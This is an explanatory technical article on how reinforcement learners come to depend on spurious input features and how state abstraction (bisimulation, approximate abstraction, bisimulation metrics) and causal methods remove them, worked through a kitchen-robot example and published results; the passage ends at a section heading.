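# Removing spurious features from a reinforcement learner's inputs: state abstraction and causal methods

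## Spurious features and the terms needed to define them

In reinforcement learning, an agent, such as a robot or a game-playing program, learns by trial and error which actions earn reward. The agent's input usually contains far more information than the task needs. A robot's camera records the lighting, the furniture and whatever moves past the window, along with the objects the robot has to handle. If some of this extra information happens to correlate with reward during training, the robot can learn to depend on it and may then fail when it changes.

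Two lines of research try to remove spurious features from the input. State abstraction merges situations that have the same rewards and the same futures. Causal inference, a set of methods for distinguishing causes from mere correlates, keeps only the variables whose relation to a target such as reward still holds when the system is deliberately changed. The two fields developed mostly separately and use different terms, but one small example can illustrate both sets.

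### A robot in a kitchen

*Invariant Causal Prediction for Block MDPs* (Zhang, Lyle and colleagues, 2020) describes a dishwashing robot whose task is unaffected by new wallpaper in the kitchen. In a simplified version with made-up numbers, the robot has one plate in front of it, dirty or clean, and can scrub it or shelve it. Scrubbing turns a dirty plate clean with probability 0.9 and leaves a clean plate clean. Shelving ends the episode (one run of the task), with a reward of 1 for a clean plate and 0 for a dirty one.

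This is a Markov decision process, or MDP: a model of sequential choice in which the current state and action fix the probabilities of the next state and the reward. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a), a reward function R(s, a) and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less. A policy π is a rule for choosing actions: π(a | s) is the probability of action a in state s. The return is the discounted sum of rewards from step t onward,

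Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …,

and the value function V(s) is the expected return of a policy that starts from state s. For a sense of scale, Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, works out that with γ = 0.99 a reward of 1 counts for 0.86 if it takes 15 steps to reach and for 0.84 if it takes 17.

The best policy in the kitchen is to scrub until the plate is clean and then shelve it. With γ = 0.9, a clean plate has value 1. The value of a dirty plate satisfies V(dirty) = 0.9 × (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × V(dirty)), so it is about 0.89.

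The robot receives an observation rather than the word "dirty" or "clean". Here the observation is a camera image, which also shows wallpaper that is blue in some kitchens and yellow in others. In a plain MDP, the observation and the state are the same. When an observation is not enough to identify the state, as when a view of a door could come from many places in a building, the problem is a partially observable MDP (POMDP), which is much harder to solve.

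### Irrelevant features and spurious ones

A feature is irrelevant if removing it from the input does not lower the best achievable return. The wallpaper is irrelevant because neither the rewards nor the plate's transitions depend on it. Whether a feature is irrelevant depends on the task and on what else the input contains, not on the training data. For example, if a sensor under the plate detects dirt as reliably as the camera does, the robot can do without either one as long as it keeps the other.

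A spurious feature is an irrelevant feature that a learner may still use because it correlates with reward or with good actions in the training data. Suppose the robot trains in two kitchens, one with blue wallpaper that receives only clean plates and one with yellow wallpaper that receives only dirty plates. The robot could learn a policy that always bases its actions on the state of the plate. It could also learn one that shelves every plate at once where the wallpaper is blue and considers the plate's state only where it is yellow. Both policies earn a return of 1 in the blue training kitchen and 0.89 in the yellow one. In a new blue kitchen with dirty plates, the first policy still earns 0.89, but the second earns 0. If the blue training kitchen had received a mixture of plates, the wallpaper would have been just as irrelevant, but the second policy would have earned less reward during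 training, giving the learner an incentive to abandon it.

Reinforcement learners do pick up shortcuts of this sort. Song, Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning*, named this failure observational overfitting and found a clear case in the video game *Sonic the Hedgehog*. They trained agents on 47 levels, with reward for horizontal progress, and tested them on 11 others. Saliency maps, which mark the pixels that most affect a network's output, highlighted the timer in the corner of the screen and background objects such as clouds, both of which correlate with progress through a level. An agent that received only the scoreboard as input still reached the training target of 5,000 points of reward. When Song and colleagues blacked out the scoreboard during training, average reward on the unseen levels rose from 1,052 to 1,141 for one network design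 and from 1,130 to 1,250 for another, with a standard deviation of 40 between runs. These gains of about a tenth are real but modest, and the clouds remained in the agents' input.

### Four kinds of unwanted feature

It matters how an unwanted feature behaves over time, because a method that copes with one kind may do nothing about another.

- Some features are constant in training. A robot that has only ever worked in one blue kitchen has no data on other wallpaper. A constant correlates with nothing, so strictly speaking it is not spurious, but it can do the same damage. A constant input merely shifts a network's output by a fixed amount, for which the other weights can compensate, so training puts little check on the weight it carries. New wallpaper changes the shift.
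- Some are fresh noise at every step, like the grain in a camera image. *Understanding Behavioral Metric Learning* (2025), a large comparison of methods on distracting tasks, simulates this with Gaussian noise drawn independently at each step. In a harder variant a linear map mixes the noise into the state variables, so that dropping a few input coordinates no longer gets rid of it.
- Some are noise with its own dynamics, like a television playing behind the sink. The same study puts natural videos behind its simulated robots, and Lee, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Why Latent Actions Fail, and How to Prevent It*, deal with background motion and camera movement in real robot footage. Here each frame helps to predict the next one, so a learner that trains by predicting its own future input gets better at it by encoding the television.
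- Some are copies or consequences of a relevant variable. Scrubbing leaves a wet patch on the counter, so a plate beside a wet patch is usually clean. Lyle (2022), in *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics*, a doctoral thesis that extends the work with Zhang, mentions a variable that simply repeats the previous step's state. Such a feature can predict reward very well, and the robot's own actions move it, right up to the day someone spills a glass of water.

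The opposite mistake is to throw out a feature that only looks irrelevant. Lyle, and Zhang and colleagues, both give the example of CartPole, a standard test problem in which a cart must keep a pole upright. The cart's position and the pole's angle are enough to predict the reward of the current step. Predicting the return also requires their velocities, because a pole that is upright but swinging fast will soon fall. In the kitchen, soap could be such a feature if scrubbing works only while there is soap left. The reward function does not include soap, so a filter that kept only the predictors of immediate reward would discard it. The robot then could not tell when to stop scrubbing and fetch more.

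### Causal graphs, interventions and environments

The soap example turns on a difference between direct and indirect influence, and causal graphs make that difference exact. The underlying object is a structural causal model. As Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026), in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, set it out, the model has four parts: background variables U that lie outside the model, the variables V inside it, a probability distribution over U, and for each variable in V a function

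vᵢ ← fᵢ(paᵢ, uᵢ)

that computes its value from some of the other variables, paᵢ, and some of the background ones. To draw the graph, one puts an arrow from every variable in paᵢ to vᵢ. Those variables are the parents of vᵢ. Its ancestors are all the variables from which a path of arrows leads to it.

In the kitchen, the reward at step t has two parents, the state of the plate and the action. The soap level at step t is an ancestor of later rewards, because it affects whether the plate is clean at step t + 1, but it is not a parent of any reward. No path leads from the wallpaper to reward. The wallpaper correlated with the state of the plates in training because both had a common cause, such as an owner who sends the dirty plates to the yellow kitchen.

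An intervention changes the function that determines one variable and leaves every other function as it was. A do-intervention, written do(W = yellow), replaces the function for W with a constant. Seeing a yellow kitchen was good evidence of dirty plates in the training data, but repainting a kitchen yellow does not make any plates dirty. A soft intervention gives W a different distribution without fixing its value, as when a decorator picks the colour by coin toss. A policy is a soft intervention on the action variable.

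The recovery rate among patients who received a treatment can differ greatly from the rate if everyone were given it, as a clinic example from Bareinboim and colleagues shows. Patients' ages, U, are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Doctors give treatment 0 to the oldest fifth and treatment 1 to everyone else. A patient recovers on treatment 0 if U is below 0.4, and on treatment 1 if U is below a slightly lower threshold, say 0.3. Given to everyone, treatment 0 would cure 40% and treatment 1 would cure 30%. But in the clinic's records, nobody on treatment 0 recovers, because they are all too old, while 37.5% of those on treatment 1 do. A learner that compared the recorded recovery rates would therefore choose treatment 1, the worse treatment.

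An environment is one of several versions of a task that share some structure but differ in the distribution of some variables. Zhang and colleagues assume that each environment results from a do-intervention or a soft intervention on a single variable in the observation. Kitchens that differ only in their wallpaper fit that assumption. The blue kitchen with clean plates and the yellow kitchen with dirty ones do not, because two things changed at once, and a learner can't determine from them what to do about a dirty plate in a blue kitchen. Invariant causal prediction (ICP), which looks for predictors that relate to a target in the same way in every environment, depends on the first kind of variation.

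### Block MDPs and exogenous noise

So far the plate and the wallpaper have been separate variables, but a camera delivers pixels. The block MDP models this situation when the task can still be solved from a single image. Du, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2019), in *Provably efficient RL with Rich Observations via Latent State Decoding*, define it with a finite set of hidden states S, a finite set of actions, a possibly infinite set of observations X, transition probabilities p(s′ | s, a) and emission probabilities q(x | s), which give the chance of observation x in hidden state s. Unlike in a general POMDP, each observation can come from only one hidden state. The set X therefore splits into disjoint blocks, one per state, and a decoding function f from X to S recovers the hidden state without error. The robot has to learn f.

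The condition allows thousands of different images to show a dirty plate, but no image may be compatible with both a dirty plate and a clean one. A plate lying face down would break the condition. Du and colleagues concede that it appears severe, but argue that efficient learning is impossible without it if rewards may depend on the hidden state in arbitrary ways.

Zhang and colleagues extend the definition to a family of environments. All of them share the same hidden states, actions, transitions p and reward function R, but each environment e has its own emission function qₑ(s, η), where η stands for everything in the image other than the state. The block condition must hold across the whole family, so an image that shows a dirty plate in one kitchen cannot show a clean plate in another. A policy that uses the image only through f and is optimal for every hidden state is then optimal in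 every kitchen of the family. In the basic version, η is fresh noise. In the relaxed block MDP, η can have its own dynamics, which may differ between environments, and its next value may also depend on the current state s, so this version can include the wet patch as well as the television.

The exogenous block MDP is narrower. Efroni, Misra and colleagues (2021), in *Provable RL with Exogenous Distractors via Multistep Inverse Dynamics*, introduced it with the picture of an agent walking past a pond, whose camera also records ducks, ripples and changing light. The hidden state of a block MDP now has two parts, z = (s, ξ). The endogenous part s is what the agent can affect, and the exogenous part ξ is the rest. Starting probabilities and transitions both factor:

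μ(z) = μ(s) · μ_ξ(ξ)

T(z′ | z, a) = T(s′ | s, a) · T_ξ(ξ′ | ξ)

The second factor of the transition does not include the action, and neither part influences the other. The formal definition does not include a condition on reward, though Efroni and colleagues state in the surrounding text that the exogenous part does not affect the task. *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning in the Presence of Exogenous Information* (2022), which studies a closely related model, includes that condition in its definition. The condition is needed here too, so exogenous noise means a ξ that actions do not affect and that does not affect reward. The split can greatly reduce the number of states the robot needs to distinguish. With two plate states and a thousand possible television scenes, there are 2,000 hidden states, but the robot only needs to distinguish the two plate states.

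Under this model, the wet patch is not exogenous, because scrubbing causes it. A hot afternoon that bakes food onto the plate is not exogenous either, even though the robot has no power over the weather, because the heat affects s. *Guaranteed Discovery of Control-Endogenous Latent States with Multi-Step Inverse Models* (2022) notes that on this point the definition is stricter than an earlier one by Dietterich and colleagues. *Multistep Inverse Is Not All You Need* (2024) points out that the split between s and ξ need not be unique. A wall clock that ticks regardless of what the robot does could belong to either, which is a reason to look for the smallest s that works.

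Exogenous noise can still be spurious. If the policy that gathered the data did not depend on ξ, then s and ξ are independent at every step. But both can drift over an episode, and they then correlate in data pooled from many steps, as with the timer in *Sonic*. Pooling data from different kitchens has a similar effect. The blue and yellow training kitchens each satisfy the definition on their own, but in the combined data the wallpaper predicts the plate's starting state, so the first of the two equations fails.

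### Why more data may not help

In ordinary overfitting, a learner mistakes an accident of a small sample for a pattern, and a larger sample corrects the mistake. A larger sample helps with camera grain but not with the two training kitchens. There, the wallpaper policy and the plate policy earn the same return after a hundred episodes and would still do so after a billion, because the data contain no case in which the two policies disagree.

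Song and colleagues define the problem exactly in a linear control task. The observation contains the state twice, once through a matrix that is the same on every level (100 coordinates by default) and once through a matrix specific to the level (1,000 coordinates). A policy can take a share α of its signal from the first copy and 1 − α from the second. On a single training level, every value of α produces the same actions and so performs equally well, but only α = 1 carries over to other levels. For a one-step version, they prove that gradient descent, the standard training procedure, does not remove the level-specific part. In their experiments, the gap between training and test performance grew roughly with the square root of the number of level-specific coordinates. The gap shrank when they added extra linear layers to the policy, so the choice of network somewhat affects which of the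 equally good solutions training reaches.

Lyle concludes that a single environment is generally not enough to identify the spurious variables, especially when they correlate closely with causal ones. The extreme case is a feature that stays constant throughout training. An abstraction that keeps this feature meets every requirement in the training environments, but not in a new environment where a coin toss disturbs the feature.

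The exceptions are when the correlation is an accident of too few episodes, or when the robot can break it by exploring. If the robot could also smear a clean plate, it would eventually face a dirty plate in the blue kitchen, and the wallpaper policy would lose reward there. Otherwise, the missing combination has to come from another environment. Adding varied environments without targeting that combination is an inefficient way to get it. In earlier experiments that Lyle cites, agents trained by standard methods needed many thousands of training environments before they coped with new ones.

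## State abstraction: when two states may be treated as one

The blue and yellow kitchens misled the robot because the training data left out a case. If the robot's designer instead has the complete MDP, with every reward and transition probability, the designer can work out exactly which differences between states the robot can ignore.

A state abstraction is a function φ from the set of states S to a set S̄ that is usually much smaller. States with the same φ(s) form a group, and the robot sees only the group. A policy π̄ for the groups also works in the original problem: in state s, the robot takes the action that π̄ prescribes for φ(s). Planning with the groups alone requires rewards and transition probabilities for them, which come from averaging over the states in each group. With weights ω(s) that add up to 1 within a group,

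R̄(s̄, a) = Σ ω(s) R(s, a), summed over s in s̄

T̄(s̄′ | s̄, a) = Σ ω(s) P(s′ | s, a), summed over s in s̄ and s′ in s̄′.

The result is an ordinary MDP with fewer states. Any φ produces one, even a φ that lumps all the states together, so whether the smaller MDP is useful depends on the conditions that φ has to meet.

### Bisimulation

The strictest of the usual conditions is bisimulation, also called model irrelevance. Givan, Dean and Greig gave it its standard treatment for MDPs in 2003. Starre (2025), in *Lost in abstraction*, a doctoral thesis on combining abstraction with learned models, states it as two requirements. States s₁ and s₂ share a group only if, for every action a, they have the same reward,

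R(s₁, a) = R(s₂, a),

and the same chance of moving to each group s̄′,

Σ P(s′ | s₁, a) = Σ P(s′ | s₂, a), summed over s′ in s̄′.

The second requirement concerns only the chance of reaching a group, and it does not matter which member of the group the robot lands in. This is how bisimulation gets rid of the television behind the sink. Group the states by plate alone. Scrubbing a dirty plate then leads to the group "clean" with probability 0.9 whatever is on the screen, because the sum covers every scene that might come next. The wet patch on the counter goes too, since it has no influence on what happens to the plate. (A feature that never varies in training is a separate difficulty, because no two states in the data differ in it.)

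The definition is circular because checking whether two states belong together requires already having the groups. Several groupings can pass the check, and the useful one is the coarsest. The grouping that puts every state in its own group always passes.

### Refining a partition by hand

Dean and Givan (1997), in *Model Minimization in Markov Decision Processes*, adapted methods for shrinking finite automata into an algorithm that finds the coarsest bisimulation. They call a partition of the states homogeneous if, for each action, all states in a block have the same probability of moving to every other block. Given any starting partition, their algorithm finds the coarsest homogeneous partition that refines it. For bisimulation, the starting partition groups states whose rewards agree for every action. The algorithm then splits any block whose states have different probabilities of moving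 to some block under the same action, and repeats this until no more splits are needed.

A four-state example illustrates state abstraction. The dishes in the sink are dirty or clean, and the wallpaper is red or blue and never changes. A robot can wash the dishes or wait. Washing dirty dishes makes them clean with probability 0.9, and clean dishes stay clean. The robot earns a reward of 1 for each step that begins with clean dishes and 0 for every other step.

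Sorting by reward gives two groups, {dirty red, dirty blue} and {clean red, clean blue}. The first pass splits neither group. Washing takes either dirty state to the clean group with probability 0.9, and waiting leaves it unchanged. The two clean states stay in the clean group whatever the robot does. The algorithm therefore stops with two groups that don't depend on the wallpaper.

Now let washing succeed with probability only 0.5 in red kitchens, perhaps because the red ones have older taps. The rewards have not changed, so the algorithm starts from the same two groups. Washing takes dirty red to the clean group with probability 0.5 and dirty blue with probability 0.9, so the dirty group splits. On the second pass the clean group stays whole, because no action leads out of it. The algorithm ends with three groups: dirty red, dirty blue, and clean.

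The wallpaper therefore matters only while the dishes are dirty. A method that could only keep or drop a whole variable would have to keep the wallpaper, and so would keep all four states.

Repeated splitting also keeps the soap feature from the earlier example. The starting partition groups "dirty with soap" and "dirty without soap" together because their rewards are the same. The first pass separates them because washing without soap never leads to the clean group. In a longer task, each split can force another among the states one step earlier, until the partition separates states whose differences affect the reward only many steps later.

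### Five schemes, from strict to loose

Bisimulation preserves the whole model, which is more than a robot needs to act well. *Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs* (Li, Walsh and Littman, 2006) sorts earlier methods into five schemes, each of which preserves less than the one before and so can merge more states.

Four of the five use action values. Q^π(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following policy π afterwards, and Q\*(s, a) is the expected return when the later actions are the best possible. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, estimates Q\* from experience. After each step, it moves its estimate for the current state and action towards the reward plus γ times the highest estimate for any action in the next state. With an abstraction, it keeps one estimate for each action in each group of states.

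*Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, by the same three researchers (Walsh, Li and Littman), restates the main theorems. The table lists these theorems beside the conditions.

| Scheme | States may share a group only if they have the same | Best policy from planning on the groups | Q-learning on the groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| φ_model (bisimulation) | rewards and chances of reaching each group, for every action | optimal | converges to an optimal policy |
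| φ_Qπ | value of every action, under every policy | optimal | converges to an optimal policy |
| φ_Q\* | value of every action, under the best policy | optimal | converges to an optimal policy |
| φ_a\* | best action and its value | optimal | may not converge unless the agent gathers data with a fixed policy; the policy it yields is optimal either way |
| φ_π\* | best action | can be suboptimal | can converge to a suboptimal policy |

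"Optimal" here means optimal in the original problem. The Q-learning results also need the usual conditions that the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often and that the size of its updates shrinks at a suitable rate. *Learning Manipulation Skills Via Hierarchical Spatial Attention* (2019), a robotics paper that uses the φ_Q\* scheme, states these conditions. Each condition in the table limits which states φ may merge but never requires it to merge any. *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a general definition with the same property, in which a type of abstraction is a yes-or-no test that every merged pair of states must pass.

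φ_Qπ can group states whose rewards arrive at different times. With γ = 0.9, a state that gives a reward of 0.9 and ends the episode has the same value as a state that gives no reward but always leads to a reward of 1 on the next step. φ_Qπ can merge these two states, whereas bisimulation separates them because their immediate rewards differ. If the second state instead leads to a choice between rewards of 1 and 0, φ_Qπ must separate the two, because a policy that chooses 0 gives the second state a lower value. φ_Q\* can still merge them, because the optimal policy chooses 1.

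φ_Qπ is looser than bisimulation only if "every policy" means every policy that treats merged states alike. Without that restriction, a policy in the first version of the four-state kitchen could wash in blue kitchens and wait in red ones, which would give the two dirty states different values even though they are bisimilar.

An example from Walsh and colleagues shows how the last three schemes differ. An agent moves around a small grid, and its state consists of its coordinates X and Y, a counter and a colour. One extra action advances the counter at a fixed cost, and another advances the colour at a cost that depends on the current colour. The counter affects nothing else, so all three schemes drop it. The colour changes the value of an action that a good policy never takes, so φ_Q\* has to keep it, but φ_a\* drops it and keeps only X and Y. The best move depends only on X, so φ_π\* drops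 Y as well, and planning with X alone produces a suboptimal policy.

Groups of states can be fine enough to express the best policy but too coarse for finding it. In the kitchen example, washing clean dishes does no harm, so "wash" is an optimal action in all four states, and φ_π\* may merge them into one. In the resulting one-state problem, washing and waiting earn the same average reward, so a planner that breaks the tie in favour of waiting never washes the dishes.

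The looser schemes are also harder to construct, since their conditions refer to values that are usually known only after the problem has been solved. Walsh and colleagues call the discovery times for φ_Q\* and φ_a\* "admittedly daunting" and justify them by reusing the abstraction on later tasks. *Off-policy Evaluation with Deeply-abstracted States* (2024) uses data gathered under one policy to estimate how well another, the target policy, would perform. This requires a version of φ_Qπ for just the target policy, but the paper says that methods for deriving such abstractions remain unclear, and it uses conditions on the model instead.

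### Finding irrelevant variables from experience

Jong and Stone (2005), in *State Abstraction Discovery from Irrelevant State Variables*, look for irrelevant variables in the output of an ordinary learner that has no model of the task. They split the state variables into a set X to keep and a set Y to drop. Y is policy irrelevant at state s if a single action is optimal in every state that agrees with s on X. In symbols, there must be an action a such that

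Q\*(s′, a) ≥ Q\*(s′, a′) for every action a′ and every s′ that matches s on X.

This is the φ_π\* condition applied to whole variables, and it can hold in one part of the state space and fail in another.

Reading the best actions off a table of learned values does not work well, because many states have several equally good actions and noise makes one of them look better. In a four-state example from the paper, two actions were both worth exactly 3, but one run of Q-learning estimated their values as 3.00 and 2.60. Anyone who trusted those estimates would conclude that Y mattered.

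Jong and Stone therefore ran Q-learning 25 times and applied the Wilcoxon signed-rank test to the 25 sets of values. For a given action and rival, the test returns a p-value close to 0 if the action is worse than the rival, close to 1 if it is better, and a random number between 0 and 1 if the two are equally good. Each candidate action's score is its lowest p-value over all rivals and all matching states. If the highest score is below 0.05, Y counts as relevant. In the four-state example, the irrelevant variable scored 0.37 and 0.73 in the two places where it could be tested, and the relevant one scored 0.001 or less.

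This test counts a variable as irrelevant unless the data show that it matters, so with too few runs a relevant variable could look irrelevant. Jong and Stone report that in their experiments the scores of relevant variables were consistently orders of magnitude below the threshold. They also describe a test that needs less experience but more computation. It fits a probability distribution over possible MDPs to the data, draws MDPs from that distribution, solves them, and counts how often the action is best.

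Testing every set of variables would take far too long. But every subset of an irrelevant set is also irrelevant, so the search can start with single variables and combine only those that pass. Each combination must still be tested, because it may be safe to drop either of two variables but not both, as with the kitchen's camera and the sensor under the plate.

The main experiment used Taxi, a standard benchmark with 500 states in which a taxi on a 5 × 5 grid has to pick up a passenger and take them to their destination. The destination should matter only once the passenger is on board. When the passenger was waiting in one corner, the test classified the destination as irrelevant wherever the taxi was. When the passenger was on board, the test classified it as relevant on all but four squares, where driving north was a good choice for every destination.

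Even when a feature is correctly found to be policy irrelevant, removing it directly is dangerous, because φ_π\* does not guarantee that the learner will still find an optimal policy. In Jong and Stone's four-state example, the first choice is between an action that gives a reward of 0 and leads to a state worth 3, and an action that gives a reward of 1 and leads to a state worth 1. The two destinations differ only in Y, and Y is policy irrelevant because the same action is optimal in both. Once they are merged, both choices appear to lead to the same place, so the learner takes the immediate reward of 1 and gets a total of 2 instead of 3.

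Their remedy is to use the abstraction only inside an option, an extended action that has its own policy and may run for many steps. The main learner still sees every variable and learns to avoid the option wherever it works badly. This also protects against errors in the rules for when a variable is irrelevant. One such rule in Taxi ignored the taxi's vertical position when it carried a passenger in the rightmost column, which is wrong if the passenger is going to the landmark in that column. On 10 × 10 maps with random walls, learners with these options reached an optimal policy much faster than plain Q-learning. But the 25 preliminary runs on the small map took about 75,000 steps each, or 1.9 million in total, so the method makes sense only if the abstraction will be used in many later tasks.

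### Approximate abstraction

Exact conditions can separate states over differences that hardly matter. If washing succeeded with probability 0.88 in red kitchens and 0.90 in blue ones, bisimulation would separate the two dirty states. Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2017), in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, replace "the same" with "within ε" and bound how much value the robot can lose as a result.

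For the approximate version of φ_Q\*, states may share a group if their optimal values differ by at most ε for every action. With rewards between 0 and 1, the best policy for the groups then loses at most

2ε / (1 − γ)²

in the original problem, from any starting state. The proof has three steps. Averaging within groups shifts values by at most ε, and this error recurs at every later step with discount γ, so the values in the abstract problem are within ε/(1 − γ) of the true ones. An action that looks best in the abstract problem can therefore be worse than the truly best action by at most twice that amount. The robot may make such a mistake at every step, and adding up the discounted losses contributes another factor of 1/(1 − γ).

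For approximate bisimulation, where rewards and the chances of reaching each group may differ by up to ε, Abel and colleagues give the bound

(2ε + 2γε(|S| − 1)) / (1 − γ)³,

where |S| is the number of original states. Starre proves a tighter one, with separate tolerances η_R for rewards and η_T for transitions:

2η_R / (1 − γ) + 2γ η_T |S̄| R_max / (1 − γ)².

It depends on the number of groups |S̄| rather than the number of states. R_max is the largest reward the robot can receive in one step.

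The kitchen with success rates of 0.88 and 0.90 illustrates how loose these bounds are. With γ = 0.9, no policy can be worth more than 10. The optimal values of the two dirty states differ by at most 0.022, so the first bound on the loss from merging them is 4.4. Abel and colleagues' bound for approximate bisimulation is 148, which is uninformative because it exceeds the maximum value of 10, and Starre's is 7.2. The true loss is zero, because washing is the right action for dirty dishes in either kitchen. The bounds do guarantee that the loss goes to zero as the differences do, which is not possible with the φ_π\* scheme, but they are a poor guide to the loss in any particular task.

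Abel and colleagues' experiments support this. They used γ = 0.95, for which the φ_Q\* bound exceeds the largest possible value once ε passes 0.025. Their compressed version of Minefield, a grid with randomly placed mines, used ε = 0.5, and performance stayed close to optimal as ε grew. In Taxi, value held up until ε reached about 0.025 and then dropped sharply. They attribute the drop to the task having a single goal: once the groups lose the information needed to reach it, the agent earns nothing. In a randomly generated MDP with 100 states, no two states had identical optimal values, so exact merging achieved no compression. Value fell smoothly as ε grew. In all of these experiments, the groups came from an MDP that the researchers had already solved, so the results show how much compression is possible but not how a learner would find it.

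Tolerance also makes the best grouping harder to compute. Two states can each be close to a third but not to each other. For example, success rates of 0.86 and 0.90 may each be close enough to 0.88 to merge with it, but too far apart to merge with each other. The groups then depend on the order in which an algorithm considers the states, so Abel and colleagues randomised that order. Even-Dar and Mansour (2003) proved in *Approximate Equivalence of Markov Decision Processes* that finding the smallest MDP equivalent to a given one up to ε is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. Bisimulation metrics avoid choosing groups by giving each pair of states a distance.

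### Why samples under an abstraction depend on the past

The bounds above assume that someone has built the abstract MDP from the true one. Starre points out that a robot that sees only groups while it learns faces a partially observable problem, since several states look the same to it, and that a sequence of groups need not behave like a sequence of states from any MDP.

In the earlier kitchen example, washing succeeds with probability 0.5 under red wallpaper and 0.9 under blue. If half the kitchens are red and the robot ignores the colour, its first wash succeeds with probability 0.7. If that wash fails, the probability that the kitchen is red rises from 1/2 to 5/6, so the second wash succeeds with probability of only about 0.57. In an MDP with a single "dirty" state, the probability of success would be the same on every attempt.

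Starre, Loog and Oliehoek (2022), in *An Analysis of Abstracted Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, show with a small example that this breaks the usual statistical guarantees. The example has one action and four states, with states 1 and 2 in group A, state 3 in group B and state 4 in group C. The agent moves to B with probability 0.6 from state 1 and 0.4 from state 2, and otherwise moves to C. B leads back to state 1, and C leads back to state 2. If the agent starts in state 1, its first move out of A is to B with probability 0.6, and its second is to B with probability 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52. If the two moves were independent, both would be to B with probability 0.6 × 0.52 = 0.312. The actual probability is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, because moving to B returns the agent to state 1, where its probability of moving to B is again 0.6.

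Most guarantees for algorithms that learn a model rely on inequalities for independent samples, so they do not carry over. Starre and colleagues replace them with an inequality for martingales, sequences in which each new error averages zero given everything that has happened so far. With N samples of an action in a group, the total error in the estimated transition probabilities exceeds ε with probability of at most

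2^|S̄| · exp(−Nε²/8).

The corresponding exponent for independent samples is −Nε²/2, so this guarantee requires roughly four times as much data. The estimates approach an average over the states in the group, weighted by how often the robot has acted from each one. If the robot changes its policy and visits more red kitchens, the weights change, and so does the abstract MDP. The change in weights does no harm under exact bisimulation, because every weighting gives the same probabilities. A block MDP also avoids the problem, because each observation belongs to only one hidden state.

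Starre and colleagues used this inequality to prove the first performance guarantee for a model-learning algorithm that observes approximately bisimilar groups instead of individual states. They adapted R-MAX, an algorithm that explores by assuming that anything it has not tried enough yields the maximum reward. The number of steps it needs grows polynomially with the number of groups rather than the number of states, but grouping adds a loss that grows with η_R and η_T. The part due to η_T increases with the square of the planning horizon.

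When data are scarce, merging states can be worthwhile even if it discards useful information, because it pools their samples. In Starre's later experiments on partially observable tasks, abstract models sometimes outperformed the full model even when they left out information needed for optimal behaviour. With enough data, the full model may catch up.

### What abstraction takes as given

Partition refinement starts from known rewards and transition probabilities. A learner has to estimate them, and it can do so only for states and actions it has tried. The data from the blue and yellow training kitchens include no dirty plate in a blue kitchen, so a learned φ could group that state with the clean plates and still fit all of the data.

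The theory also concerns one MDP at a time, and a variable that is irrelevant in one may matter in the next. Walsh and colleagues' transfer algorithm solves a sample of related tasks, uses the chosen scheme to find the relevant variables in each, and keeps any variable that was relevant in at least one. Their guarantees for a new task require a large sample, and they note that the selected variables may be insufficient if the sample is small or the new task is unusual. The algorithm may also keep variables that most tasks don't need. If the wallpaper mattered in a single sampled task, it would stay in the input for every task.

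The groups also depend on the reward function. In the first four-state kitchen, washing succeeds with probability 0.9 under either wallpaper. If the owner rewards only clean dishes in red kitchens, the starting partition is {clean red} and {dirty red, dirty blue, clean blue}. Washing can take dirty red to the rewarded group, but no action can take the blue states there, so the second group splits into {dirty red} and {dirty blue, clean blue}, and refinement stops. The learner now needs to know the wallpaper colour, and it needs to know whether the dishes are clean only in red kitchens. If the owner rewarded nothing, all four states would form a single group.

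An abstraction built for one reward function can therefore discard information that matters for another. In the talk *Abstraction Discovery*, Stone (2023) discusses policy irrelevance and then a 2022 method that builds its abstraction from the causal structure of the transitions, so the abstraction does not depend on the task.

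## Learning state abstractions from images and noisy sensors

A robot that learns from camera images almost never receives the same image twice, so it has to estimate what follows one image from what followed similar ones. Its estimates for two images of the same dirty plate will differ at least slightly, so exact bisimulation puts every image in its own group.

In continuous tasks, even perfect estimates would not help. In CartPole, poles leaning by 3.0 and 3.1 degrees have slightly different futures, so they belong in different groups, and there are infinitely many such groups. The grouping also doesn't record how similar the groups are, so two nearly identical states in different groups count as no more alike than two states with nothing in common. *DeepMDP* (2019) describes this as the "all-or-nothing" nature of bisimulation.

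### From groups to distances

Ferns, Panangaden and Precup (2004), in *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes*, replaced the yes-or-no test with a distance, the bisimulation metric. With the usual weights, the distance between observations x₁ and x₂ is

d(x₁, x₂) = maxₐ ( |R(x₁, a) − R(x₂, a)| + γ W_d(P(· | x₁, a), P(· | x₂, a)) ).

The first term compares immediate rewards, and the second compares where the action leads. W_d is the Wasserstein distance. *Metrics and continuity in reinforcement learning* (2021) explains it as the minimum total distance, weighted by the probability moved, needed to turn one probability distribution into another, where the distance from y to y′ is d(y, y′). Two observations are at distance zero exactly when they are bisimilar.

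The definition is circular, since d appears on both sides. One can compute d by starting with d = 0 for every pair, evaluating the right-hand side, and repeatedly feeding the result back in. Each pass multiplies the remaining error by at most γ, so the estimates converge to a single answer, called the fixed point. *MICo* (2021) notes that any other starting distance leads to the same fixed point.

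In the four-state kitchen, washing succeeds with probability 0.88 under red wallpaper and 0.90 under blue, and γ = 0.9. The distance between a clean state and a dirty one is 10, because a robot that waits forever collects a reward of 1 at every step in the clean state and nothing in the dirty one. Washing sends 0.02 more probability to "clean" in the blue kitchen, which adds 0.02 × 10 = 0.2 to the transport distance. Another 0.10 of probability is on "dirty" in both kitchens and adds 0.10 × d, where d is the distance between the two dirty states. This gives d = 0.9 × (0.2 + 0.1d), so d is about 0.20. By this measure, the two dirty states are about fifty times closer to each other than to the clean states.

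The optimal values of two states also never differ by more than the distance the metric assigns them. Here the values differ by 0.022 and the distance is 0.20, so the bound holds but is loose.

### Why exogenous noise adds no distance

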